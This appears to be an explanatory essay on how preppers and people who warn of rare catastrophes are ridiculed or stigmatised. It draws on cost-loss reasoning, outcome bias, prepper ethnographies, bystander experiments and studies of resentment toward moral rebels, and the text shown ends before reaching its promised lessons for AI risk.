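# How societies treat people who prepare for low-probability catastrophes, and the lessons for AI risk

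## What does it mean to prepare for an unlikely catastrophe?

Disaster preparedness is the work people do before a disaster to reduce the harm it causes. Most of it deals with familiar hazards such as house fires and winter storms. A smaller part deals with tail risks, which are unlikely events that would cause very large losses, such as a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a pandemic that kills tens of millions. They are named after the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve, which represent rare and extreme outcomes. People who prepare for tail risks or publicly warn of them have often been mocked, and some think this leaves everyone less prepared. The question of how to treat such people now extends to those who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

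### Households, officials and warners

The phrase "people who prepare" often covers groups with little in common. Preppers are private individuals who store supplies and learn skills to get through a disaster without outside help. The word covers everyone from a family with a camping stove and a month of tinned food to the owner of a furnished bunker, and no clear line separates a prepper from a careful householder. Preppers spend their own money and mostly protect themselves.

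Officials plan on behalf of other people, with public money. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) marks special hazard areas on its flood maps wherever the yearly chance of a flood is 1% or more, according to its *What Are Flood Maps?* People don't usually call flood engineers preppers, even though they plan for a flood that most residents of those areas won't see in any given decade.

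Warners say publicly that a catastrophe is possible and call for action. A warner may be an epidemiologist or a street campaigner, and may not have stored any emergency supplies. The burden of a warning falls mainly on the people who act on it.

One person can belong to all of these groups, but ridicule affects each group differently. A prepper whose neighbours laugh can carry on in private. An official needs a budget, and the politicians who grant it may fear looking foolish. A warner needs people to listen, so losing standing directly undermines the work. A survey about bunker owners therefore doesn't show how ministers treat epidemiologists.

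### Stigma and disagreement

Sociologists' standard starting point on stigma is Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), which defines it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and reduces its bearer in other people's minds "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". Goffman added that whether an attribute discredits someone depends on how it fits the stereotype of what that person should be. A middle-class boy can walk into a public library without worrying about who sees him, but a professional criminal whom Goffman quotes first looked over his shoulder in case anyone he knew was watching. People judge stored food in a similar way. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has long told its members to keep a reserve, so a full cellar is ordinary good conduct in a devout household, while the same supplies may need explaining in a city flat.

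Goffman also distinguished the "discredited", whose difference is already known or visible, from the "discreditable", who can still hide it. Most preppers are discreditable in this sense because they can keep their supplies out of sight, but people who warn the public can't hide their concern.

*Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) uses a narrower definition, under which stigma requires several things to happen together: people label a difference, link the label to a negative stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and impose a loss of status and discrimination on the labelled group. The people doing the labelling must also have enough power for this to have serious consequences. In the paper's example, patients on a psychiatric ward call some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. Every other element is present in some form, but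 the staff do not become a stigmatised group because the patients lack that power. Link and Phelan point out that without the condition about power, lawyers and politicians would also count as stigmatised.

Under this definition, a late-night television joke about preppers becomes stigma only to the extent that people who control jobs, grants, publication or airtime treat people worse for being labelled preppers. Link and Phelan stress that stigma is a matter of degree. They also describe harms that require no hostile act at the time. People who expect rejection may act more defensively or avoid contact, and a stigmatised illness may attract less research money, which hurts even patients whom nobody has insulted. Link and Phelan mainly had mental illness in mind, and whether anything comparable happens to people who study or forecast disasters is an empirical question.

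Reasoned disagreement differs from stigma, although real disputes mix the two. A critic who thinks a warner has overestimated a risk is disputing a claim, and better evidence should change the critic's mind. Discounting a source that has often been wrong is not stigma either, which is why the base rate of true warnings (the share of warnings that come true) matters so much. Stigma attaches to the person, so listeners give less weight to whatever that person says next.

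A 1987 experiment that Link and Phelan recount shows how researchers can isolate the effect of a label. Participants read a description of a person who was labeled, at random, either a "former mental patient" or a "former back-pain patient". The researchers also measured how dangerous each participant believed mental patients to be. That belief predicted rejection of the person only when the label was "former mental patient". Because of the random assignment, the difference has to come from the label. A researcher could run the same kind of experiment with a forecast, crediting it to a prepper in one version and to an engineer in the other.

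### When a precaution is worth its cost

Telling a foolish precaution from a sensible one requires a standard that doesn't depend on whether other people find it ridiculous. Weather forecasters have a simple one. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who will lose L if bad weather comes but can avoid the loss by paying C beforehand. The expected loss is the probability of bad weather, p, multiplied by L, so the person should pay when p × L is greater than C. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the person should take it whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

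That version assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Few do, so the rule needs one more term, r, the share of the loss that the precaution averts:

p × r × L > C

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would do $200,000 of damage. Barriers that prevent 60% of the damage would save an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $1,200 a year. If they cost $800 a year to buy and maintain, the owner should have them. If they prevented only 30% of the damage, or the annual chance of a flood were only 0.5%, the average saving would drop to $600 and the owner should not.

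A sensible person can reject a precaution because they think the event is less likely than the warner says, the damage would be smaller, the measure would not work, or it costs too much. Only the first reason is a disagreement about how likely the danger is. Someone can accept the warner's frightening estimate of the probability and still oppose the remedy because they think it would have almost no effect.

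The rule is harder to apply to tail risks than to floods, because engineers can estimate p for a river from long records, but nobody has a record of repeated nuclear wars. Palmer and Richardson allow L to include human suffering, provided someone can put a number on it. When the loss is millions of lives, p times L can justify almost any expense, even if p is tiny. Someone warning of a catastrophe can then justify preparing for it, at least on paper, by choosing a large enough L. Critics reasonably distrust a calculation that depends on a probability nobody can check, but the inability to check it does not make it zero. The rule does not settle such disputes, but it does show which number the two sides disagree about.

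### Why outcomes are poor evidence

Suppose the owner buys the barriers and stays for 30 years. The chance of a year without a flood is 0.99, so the chance of 30 such years in a row is 0.99^30, or about 74%. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives the complementary figure, a 26% chance that a home in such a zone floods during a 30-year mortgage. The purchase is correct even though, about three times in four, the owner will have spent $24,000 on barriers that never hold back a flood.

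The gain appears only across many houses. If 1,000 such houses stood along different rivers, so that they did not all flood at once, their owners would together spend $24 million over the 30 years. They could expect about 300 floods, and the barriers would save $120,000 in each, or $36 million in all, leaving the group $12 million ahead. Yet about 740 of the 1,000 owners would never have a flood, and a neighbour who bought no barriers could correctly tell any of them that the barriers had saved them nothing.

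The imbalance is worse for rarer events. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of 30 quiet years is 97%. This also limits what anyone can learn from a quiet period. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right, 30 quiet years should raise the observer's confidence in the lower figure only to about 57%, because both estimates make 30 quiet years likely. Quiet years count heavily against a much higher estimate. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of 30 quiet years would be about 4%. A long quiet period can therefore do much more to discredit someone who warns that disaster is imminent than someone who warns that it is unlikely but possible.

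People tend to judge a decision partly by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the result of each. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good.

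The first of those studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online, after registering their plan in advance. They also dropped the original design, in which the same participants judged both good and bad outcomes. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful. Participants judged other people's choices in short written cases, none of which involved anyone preparing for a catastrophe. Still, the result plausibly extends to the flood barriers, because an unused barrier looks like a bad outcome and people tend to take bad outcomes as a sign of bad thinking.

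Warnings also become less effective as years pass without a disaster. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* draws on experiments in which a warning had less effect on people who had already taken a rare risk safely. One of its examples is unprotected sex without ill effects. Even an early warning may weaken after many safe experiences. Because nearly everyone's experience of a rare hazard is safe, nearly everyone has personal evidence that the warner exaggerates.

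### Hits, misses and false alarms

The same reasoning applies to warnings. A warning either comes or does not, and so does the event, which gives four outcomes.

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Nobody warns** | Miss | Correct silence |

If someone warns of a catastrophe, nobody acts, and the catastrophe then happens, the case counts as a hit in the table because the warning was right. But the harm is the same as if no one had warned. When judging how well a society prepared, rather than how well someone forecast, it makes sense to count the case as a miss.

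People who warn of danger can miss fewer real threats only by accepting more false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith work out this tradeoff for Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each leave work for an hour at $10 an hour, they lose $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. Since $60 is a tenth of $600, the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Under this policy, as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false. The villagers in the fable gave up on him after a false alarm rate of about 67%, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the villagers may have been at fault.

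Roulston and Smith then assume that fewer people respond to warnings as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the share who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, and forecasts of every probability are equally frequent. The best threshold for warning then rises to about 58%, even when precautions cost almost nothing. A forecaster who used that threshold for tail risks would almost never issue a warning. The result depends on the assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. It therefore shows how distrust could affect warnings, but not how much distrust there is.

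The table also has no place for a warning that people heed so well that the disaster never happens. From outside, that case looks the same as a false alarm, so the effort seems unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. In a radio interview, the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem gave the year 2000 computer problem as the best example and concluded that "you never can win" (WJCT, *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness*, 2022).

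The paradox makes preparation hard to judge, and it also provides an excuse. Someone who warned of a disaster that never came can always say the warning prevented it. Checking that claim requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and the best source is often a similar place that did less. Kayyem compares two Japanese nuclear plants struck by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima and was hit harder, but on Kayyem's account its staff had prepared to shut it down safely, and it did not melt down. Without Fukushima as a comparison, Onagawa's precautions might have seemed excessive. No such comparison is available for a catastrophe that would strike the whole world at once.

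### The problem of cause

People who mocked preparation are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the mockery reduced preparation. If newspapers ridicule a shelter programme and the government then cuts its budget, ministers may have feared the ridicule. They may also have decided that the shelters cost too much or would not work, or given in to opponents who disliked the policy behind them. The warning that led to the programme may also have been wrong.

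Ridicule can result from a lack of preparation as well as cause it. Once a government drops a programme, the few people who still prepare look odder than before and attract more jokes. Both can also come from a single belief, since people who think a risk is negligible will laugh at those who prepare for it and decline to pay for precautions. In that case, stopping the jokes would not lead to more preparation.

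Link and Phelan describe a similar problem in research on stigma. Researchers who study how one stigma affects one outcome usually find that many other factors affect that outcome too. Link and Phelan warn against concluding that stigma matters little, since it can affect many parts of a life at once and a study of one part will miss the rest. That is a reason to look widely for effects, but researchers still have to demonstrate them. Better evidence would be a minister's private note that cites the fear of looking ridiculous, two programmes with similar costs and risks of which the press mocked only one, or an experiment that changes only the label. Without such evidence, a large collection of jokes about bunkers can't show whether ridicule did great damage or none.

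## Are preppers looked down on, and by whom?

Preppers often believe that other people think they are paranoid. Researchers who have spent time with them in the United States and Europe describe preppers who hide their supplies, joke about themselves or distrust journalists. Hardly anyone has asked other people what they think of preppers, so their actual views are much less clear.

### Where the reputation came from

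In the 1970s, Americans who prepared to survive a disaster on their own were usually known as survivalists. In Sapiens' *For Preppers, the Apocalypse Is Just Another Disaster*, the anthropologist Chad Huddleston explains how that name got a bad reputation. The movement came to include racist, religious and anti-communist groups, some of which believed communists had secretly taken over the government. Its anti-government wing mostly fell apart in the 1990s, the decade of the deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge in Idaho and Waco in Texas and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. In the 2000s, many survivalists with no political aims began calling themselves preppers, but the media soon associated the new name with the old movement.

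The best-known programme about preppers was *Doomsday Preppers*, which the National Geographic channel broadcast from 2012 to 2014. It inspired the psychologist Adam Fetterman to study prepping beliefs. In the European Journal of Personality's *A conversation with Adam Fetterman*, he recalled that the people on it often stockpiled food and ammunition because they thought doomsday was near and expected other survivors to turn violent. *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns* (Mills, 2018) quotes a Californian prepper who complained that the programme showed people preparing for one particular disaster, when the point was to be self-sufficient whatever happened.

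Some academics also based their view of preppers on the series. Mills notes that the film scholar Gwendolyn Audrey Foster, working from it, found "fascistic" and "paranoid" attitudes among preppers. Television producers have good reason to pick unusual people, so the cast is not a reliable guide to preppers in general. Huddleston thinks such programmes fixed the stereotype in the public mind. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements of viewers' opinions before and after watching.

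### Preppers at home

Mills found little of this when he interviewed 39 preppers in 18 US states between March and November 2014, often staying with a family for three or four days. Most had supplies for no more than a few months, kept them in a garage or spare room, and expected any disaster to pass. Only one couple had a bunker. The preppers did not know whether they would ever need their supplies. Ten of them compared prepping to an insurance policy, and the same reasoning justifies the flood barriers.

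The preppers' fears came largely from the news. Without prompting, 32 of the 39 brought up Ebola and the Islamic State group, the biggest disaster stories of those months. Several said that official advice to store water or plan ahead had encouraged them. They still knew their reputation, and one man in New Mexico asked Mills, "Am I paranoid or crazy … or what?"

Huddleston was similarly surprised. He expected his first prepper meeting, in St. Louis in 2008, to be in a shadowy back room full of people glancing over their shoulders, but it was in a bright banquet room with checked tablecloths and a sign-in sheet for names and phone numbers. He then studied a group of about 50 Midwestern preppers for three years. Most had full-time jobs and worried mainly about storms, house fires and power cuts. He has since become a prepper himself, so he knows the subject well but is also sympathetic to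 preppers.

*Awakening from the Sleep-walking Society* (Barker, 2022) draws on 18 interviews, more than a dozen prepper gatherings and several years of reading online groups to collect what preppers in Britain call their awakening stories. One man began prepping after cluster headaches took over his life. Another had escaped a house fire as a child, and a woman had nursed her dying mother with what she felt was too little help. These people had learned that the help they counted on might not come. Their stories also justify an unusual habit to sceptical listeners, and Barker criticises other researchers for treating them as little more than that. The stories can be sincere and still serve as a defence, which people who buy home insurance rarely feel they need.

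All these researchers could interview only preppers who were willing to talk to them. Mills recruited through prepping websites, and someone who expected a race war might not have replied to a British academic. A random sample is hardly possible because, as Crockford (2021) points out in *Survivalists and Preppers*, survivalists have few organisations and no formal membership to count. The interviews therefore show that not all preppers are waiting for the apocalypse, but they can't show how many are. *Preparedness Behavior and the Apocalypse* reports a strong association between apocalyptic beliefs and preparing for disaster in a US survey from early 2021. Both findings can be true if believers prepare more than other people but are a minority of those who prepare.

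### How preppers defend themselves

Campbell, Sinclair and Browne (2019), in *Preparing for a World without Markets*, studied how preppers answer the charge of paranoia. Between August and October 2017 they analysed more than 1,000 discussion threads on three online forums for European preppers. One researcher openly joined the largest forum and posted about 180 times. They also interviewed seven preppers at length. Members were suspicious from the start because journalists had previously joined and written articles full of stereotypes.

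Campbell and colleagues sorted the members' arguments into four kinds. One, "vulnerabilising", means arguing that modern markets are fragile because food supplies and pensions depend on long chains of other systems, so one failure can spread. A young lawyer told the researchers he would never have a pension because "the maths doesn't add up". Another, "common-sensing", presents prepping as ordinary good housekeeping. One man advised buying two packets of cereal when it is on offer and putting the spare under the stairs.

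In "othering", preppers who see themselves as sensible distinguish themselves from a public they see as helpless and from American preppers, whose websites, according to one member, harbour "whackos". "Unblackboxing" takes its name from the sociology of science, where a black box is a device that people use without knowing how it works. Preppers claim authority by knowing how such devices work and how to manage without them. One interviewee could make a shelter from bin bags, and another switched off the power at home for a weekend to practise.

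Members most wanted to avoid being called "paranoid", and some did so by joking about it first. One man appeared on a video call in a gas mask and full military dress, waited for the interviewer to laugh, and then said he was much more normal than that. Outsiders were not as free to joke. When the researcher on the forum made light of being trapped in a car in a snowstorm, a moderator told him off.

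Members were touchiest about the largest disasters. Asked about nuclear fallout, one replied sarcastically that this must be what "all you nutters" were preparing for, and others complained that journalists always wanted to talk about such things. The man with the gas mask thought that AI might one day replace humanity, but not soon enough for anyone alive to worry about. Campbell and colleagues interpret this as a way of defending preparation for nearer threats. If they are right, preppers try to earn respect partly by distancing themselves from the tail risks that outsiders associate with them.

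### Why people hide their supplies

Preppers may hide their supplies because they are embarrassed or because stored food is worth stealing, so secrecy alone is not good evidence of stigma. Kerrane, Kerrane and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 British mothers between January and April 2019 for *(Invisible) Displays of Survivalist Intensive Motherhood among UK Brexit Preppers*. Britain was due to leave the European Union at the end of March, possibly without a trade agreement, and large grocers had warned the government of serious disruption to food supplies. The women belonged to online groups for people stocking up, and none had formally prepped before.

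Some preppers hid tins under floorboards, behind kitchen units and in an unused fireplace. One mother split her supplies between several places so that a burglar would not find them all, and fitted extra locks to her doors. Another was glad she had told nobody, because in a shortage people would come to her first. Both feared theft or desperate neighbours, and would have had that reason to hide their food even if everyone had admired preppers.

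Other remarks suggest a fear of ridicule. One mother was wary about whom she told, and mentioned her supplies to colleagues only as a joke about "prepping for the apocalypse". The joke would be a poor defence against theft, since it reveals that she has supplies, but it is a good way to avoid seeming odd. Kerrane and colleagues conclude that the women hid their stocks partly to avoid being thought eccentric or neurotic. This is plausible, but most of the women they quote about hiding places talk about theft. One woman feared the disgrace of being unprepared, since people might call social services if she had no food for her children.

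Preppers can also have gentler reasons for secrecy. The man in Barker's study who had escaped the house fire didn't tell his elderly mother about his prepping because he didn't want to alarm her.

### Contempt for the unprepared

Preppers also look down on other people. In the stories that Barker collected, the rest of society consists of "sheeple" who ignore the signs of crisis. Campbell and colleagues use the term "Dependent Civilian" for the preppers' idea of a complacent shopper who trusts that the shops will always be open. They found echoes of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper on the forums, where members imagined the people who had laughed at them coming to ask for water. Members also scorned other preppers. One said that American preppers "have no skills", and another dismissed bushcraft enthusiasts as people who carve spoons. The mothers stocking up for Brexit disapproved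 of panic buyers, and one wanted to shout at friends who posted online about their children's football and baking instead of buying tins.

By Link and Phelan's definition, this contempt is not stigma, because preppers have little power over the people they despise, just as the psychiatric patients had little power over the staff they joked about. But the definition also makes it harder to call preppers stigmatised, because the interviews in these studies offer little evidence of discrimination. The preppers complain mainly of being laughed at and of unflattering journalism, which are mild harms compared with losing a job or a home, though some may have suffered worse.

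### What the critics get right

Some criticism of preppers is about the effects of what they do, and hoarding is the simplest example. A household that clears a shelf during a shortage takes food from other people, but buying an extra packet of pasta now and then while the shops are full does no harm, and means the household will need less when supplies run short. One of the Brexit mothers bought only "a couple of things extra a month", though not everyone stocks up so gradually.

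Even patient prepping takes money and space. The Brexit mothers were middle-class and could afford food dehydrators and vacuum packers. In YouGov's *Prepping* (2025), a survey of 1,030 Danes aged 25 and over, 58% of those with no shed, cellar or similar storage had made no preparations, compared with 41% of everyone surveyed. A government that left preparation to households would do least for the people with the smallest homes and incomes.

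Critics also dislike the idea of an armed loner defending his supplies against his neighbours. This image is partly accurate. Almost all the preppers Huddleston interviewed owned a gun, and most owned several. Even on the European forums, where guns mattered less, members hid their names and addresses from one another and saw neighbours as a possible threat. People with this attitude may be reluctant to share information or supplies in a disaster, when cooperation matters most. Huddleston's preppers were more sociable. Many held public events at libraries on subjects such as first aid, and a handful reportedly went to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina to hand out food and water.

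Some preppers have links to extremism, though Huddleston thinks they are a small minority. Many "three percenters", members of an American militia movement, also call themselves preppers, and some reportedly went to the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in military gear. They later said they did not want to align themselves with racist groups. Mills, interviewed in *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026), described the prepper movement as historically right-leaning, with fears that grew under Presidents Obama and Biden. Fetterman found that people with stronger prepping beliefs also tended to be more cynical and more inclined to believe in conspiracies. He suggested that such beliefs might, at the extreme, help militias to form, but called this "mere speculation". It is reasonable to be wary of heavily armed people who think the government is their enemy, but unfair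 to treat everyone who stores water the same way.

### What outsiders think

Huddleston gives one of the few direct observations of how outsiders react to preppers. In October 2010 he joined a police training exercise in which preppers played terrorists. Several officers admitted afterwards that the preppers made them nervous, because the preppers knew police tactics and many owned civilian versions of police rifles. Some of the officers became comfortable after several more sessions, and after a couple of years their commander said he would consider using some of the preppers in an emergency. This is a single anecdote, and the officers were reacting to skill with weapons, which few people who store extra tinned food would show.

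Large surveys mostly measure attitudes to preparation rather than to preppers, and people generally approve of preparation. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), 69% of 10,791 adults thought it important to be prepared for emergencies that are unlikely to happen, and only 7% disagreed. Yet only 13% thought their own household was largely or totally prepared. Embarrassment could explain part of that gap, but there are more ordinary explanations. The headline of Influence's *Emergency preparedness* (2026), a comment on the survey for public relations professionals, calls preparation "too expensive, worrying and wasteful".

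The Danish answers are similar. Among people who had done nothing to prepare, 33% thought it was unnecessary or the risk was low, 17% disliked thinking about it and 15% lacked space. YouGov didn't list fear of looking foolish as a reason, so the survey doesn't rule it out, although 16% chose "other". When asked about the drawbacks of prepping, 43% of all Danes surveyed said it could cause needless fear, but only 9% said it could create distance from people who don't prep. About half had talked to family or friends about preparing for a crisis, so the subject is hardly taboo in Denmark.

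None of this shows what people think of preppers. Someone can approve of keeping three days' water and still laugh at a neighbour who has a year's supply. Fetterman and his colleagues came closer to the question with a questionnaire on preppers' beliefs about such things as fear of other people after a collapse, scarce resources and the need to prepare. They found that ordinary people commonly held these beliefs. In daily diaries, belief in the need to prep rose just after the Brexit vote and after Donald Trump's election in 2016. If so many people partly agree with preppers, mockery of them may have more to do with the label, or with extreme cases, than with the basic idea. But people can agree that it makes sense to prepare without respecting preppers, and the questionnaire did not measure respect.

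None of these researchers ran an experiment like the one with the former mental patient, which would be more informative. Participants would all read about the same family with three months of food, but half would read that the family were preppers and half that they were following Red Cross advice.

### The boom of late 2026

Household prepping seems to have risen sharply in the United States in the autumn of 2026. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) links the rise to outages that had disrupted flights and other services, fears of AI-led cyberattacks, and a Pentagon plan for military bases to manage for at least 90 days without outside help. British and European officials had also been urging households to store three days of supplies. The survival retailer Survival Frog told Lotz that its sales between 27 October and 16 November were up 450% on earlier weeks, and that most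 of its recent buyers were new customers. The company profits from the trend, and its sales figure covers only three weeks.

Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that friends had wondered whether to build a bunker or store extra food and water. He advised against both because the administration did not see a crisis coming. President Trump had also said, earlier in November, that Americans did not need to stock up. Both men disputed the danger without mocking preppers. Vance's advice was too broad, though, because the two precautions are very different. A bunker is expensive and has few other uses, whereas a family can eat its spare food, so the food may be worth buying even when the chance of a crisis is very small.

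It is harder to tell whether the word "prepper" has become more respectable. Survival Frog's founder told Lotz that prepping seemed "much more mainstream now", and a woman who coaches new preppers online said that people who would once have looked down on it were now concerned, though both benefit from saying so. The change began before 2026. Reason (2024) cited a Reuters report on a survival show in Colorado where Latino families and "hippy moms" mingled with bearded white men. It also cited a FEMA survey in which 55% of American adults said they had taken at least three of twelve recommended steps to prepare in 2022. Yet in November 2026 Walker still felt the need to tell readers that preparing for a catastrophe "doesn't make you a conspiracy theorist". Mills told Lotz that some people were taking up "lightweight versions" of prepping, which they can do without calling themselves preppers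 or thinking better of people who do.

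## Why do warnings and precautions attract ridicule?

Interviews with preppers show that many expect other people to laugh at them, but not why people would. Psychologists and sociologists have suggested several reasons, mostly from studies of other subjects, such as fire alarms or vegetarians. But some experiments suggest that people respect someone who tells them about a danger.

### Other people's calm

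In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two of the researchers' accomplices, who ignored it (Kinateder and Warren, 2016, *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*).

When three real participants were in the room together, someone reported the smoke in 38% of groups. Kinateder and Warren describe this figure as a share of participants, but Latané and Darley were counting groups. If each member had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), at least one of the three would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

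Latané and Darley thought that people who see an ambiguous sign of danger check how others are reacting while trying to appear calm themselves. Everyone then sees calm people and concludes that nothing is wrong. In their experiment, students who stayed in a room as it filled with smoke tended to explain the smoke as something harmless, such as steam.

Kinateder and Warren ran a similar experiment with a fire alarm. They told 150 volunteers that the study was about visual attention, gave them a picture-matching task and set off the alarm ten minutes in. Half the volunteers were in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 walked to the exit. Another 50 were with an accomplice who left, and 38 of them left too. The remaining 50 were with an accomplice who glanced at the alarm and carried on working, and only 9 of them left. The contrast was sharper in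 the real laboratory, where the published odds ratios imply that 17 of 25 people left when alone, 23 of 25 with an accomplice who left and 3 of 25 with one who stayed.

Other people's behaviour matters less when the danger is obvious. The Psychologist reported an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with another person present did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a later review of the wider research by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, gives one explanation consistent with its findings, which is that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. Similarly, a study summarised in *Use of immersive virtual reality-based experiments to study tactical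 decision-making* (2023) found that in evacuations, people rely on others more when the cue to leave is unclear.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, bus passengers who knew they were in an evacuation experiment stayed in their seats while artificial smoke surrounded the bus, even after a siren started. No one left until a recorded voice told them to, and the first to leave went in groups of four and five. In real typhoons, according to *Evacuate or Stay*, people are much more likely to evacuate if their friends or relatives do.

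This explanation seems to fit tail risks, since the signs can stay ambiguous for decades while nearly everyone carries on as usual. Other people's calm about these risks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A colleague who ignores a fire alarm may know there is a drill every Tuesday, but a neighbour who is relaxed about nuclear war probably knows no more about it than anyone else.

These experiments measured inaction, and nobody in them mocked the people who left. But if everyone takes calm as a sign of safety, the one person who gets up looks mistaken, which could invite ridicule, and others may stay seated to avoid looking the same. Kinateder and Warren's questionnaire slightly supports this idea. The accomplice's behaviour strongly affected who left but had no statistically reliable effect on how much risk people said they had felt, so some of those who stayed may have been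 embarrassed to leave rather than convinced that they were safe. The accomplice who walked out also persuaded others to follow, so a visible precaution can encourage imitation as well as mockery.

### Caution as a reproach

A precaution may annoy people because it seems to criticise those who haven't taken it. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) tested a version of this idea in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*. In the task described in *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017), participants played detective and chose the most likely burglar from three suspects. The researchers had written the suspects' descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the only black man. Participants then read a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive.

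People who had made the accusation tended to dislike someone who refused to make it, while onlookers who had not done the task didn't. Monin and colleagues concluded that the refusal threatened the self-image of people who had gone along, who expected the refuser to look down on them.

The evidence for this is shaky. A team repeated the last of the four studies online with 75 people and did not get a statistically significant result. Participants did rate the refuser lower than the person who complied, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Monin objected that the replication had replaced an eight-minute essay, meant to make some participants feel good about themselves, with a short online question. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* argues that the replication was too small, but also that the original results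 look suspiciously close to the threshold for significance. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists a second failed replication, published in 2023. The effect may exist, but it is probably smaller than the first studies suggested.

Vegetarians are a more familiar example. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students who most expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave the most negative words (a correlation of −0.52). Yet on average the students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than other people.

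In a second study, 255 meat-eaters rated vegetarians either before or after considering how vegetarians would judge them. Those who considered it first were harsher, but only by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. The fear of judgment behind this was partly mistaken, because vegetarians in a follow-up survey rated meat-eaters as slightly immoral, but much less so than meat-eaters expected.

In the second study, the people who had just judged vegetarians more harshly were, if anything, a little less keen on eating meat. Minson and Monin hadn't predicted this and called their explanation speculative, but they suggested that disparaging the messenger might reduce people's need to reject the message. If the same were true of disasters, people who mocked a neighbor for preparing might then be more willing to store some water themselves.

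None of these studies was about preparing for disasters. Vegetarians often say that eating meat is wrong, which criticises anyone at the table who eats it, while someone who installs flood barriers implies at most that the neighbours are imprudent. The implied criticism is stronger when other people depend on the precaution, as children depend on their parents to keep food in the house.

Face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic are a closer comparison, because a mask is a visible precaution that also protects others. Informants in *Exploring the Role of Infodemics in People's Incompliance with Preventive Measures*, a study of a conflict zone, said that people bullied mask-wearers and accused them of spreading fear, and that some people stopped wearing masks as a result. This is unusually direct evidence that social pressure can make people abandon a precaution. But the bullies also suspected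 the wearers of having the virus, which reflects fear of infection rather than resentment at feeling reproached. *The effect of messaging and gender on intentions*, by Capraro and Barcelo, surveyed 2,459 people and found that men agreed more than women that covering one's face was shameful, uncool and a sign of weakness. These men seem to have objected to looking frightened.

Attitudes to masks also changed quickly, and the same mask could make its wearer look selfish, sensible or overanxious depending on the month. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Mask wearing was a risk factor for covid related discrimination* said mask-wearers were more open to discrimination early in the pandemic, when masks were rarer. Many interviewees in *The Social Meanings of Artifacts*, from countries including Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, described a complete reversal. In April 2020 some thought it immoral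 to wear a mask, because masks were scarce and might not work, and by October they thought it immoral not to. *‘Distancers’ and ‘non‐distancers’* suggested that people who kept their distance after the rules relaxed might in turn attract disapproval, though this was a prediction, not a finding.

### Trouble picturing the worst

The American sociologist Karen Cerulo gave a cultural explanation in *Never Saw It Coming* (2006). She argued that people picture the best outcomes in detail and leave the worst ones vague, a habit she called positive asymmetry. Psychologists had noticed something similar in individuals, but Cerulo focused on how groups teach it. An engaged couple, for example, hears a lot about happy marriages and very little about divorce. She described doctors and computer technicians as exceptions because they learn at work to look for what could go wrong, and she thought this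 helped them respond well to the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the year 2000 computer problem.

If Cerulo is right, a warner is describing in detail something that listeners can hardly imagine, and may sound obsessive for that reason alone. She illustrates the habit of overlooking the worst with interviews, surveys, fiction, news reports and official records from many parts of life, but she did not run an experiment. She was also explaining the habit itself more than the ridicule of people who don't share it.

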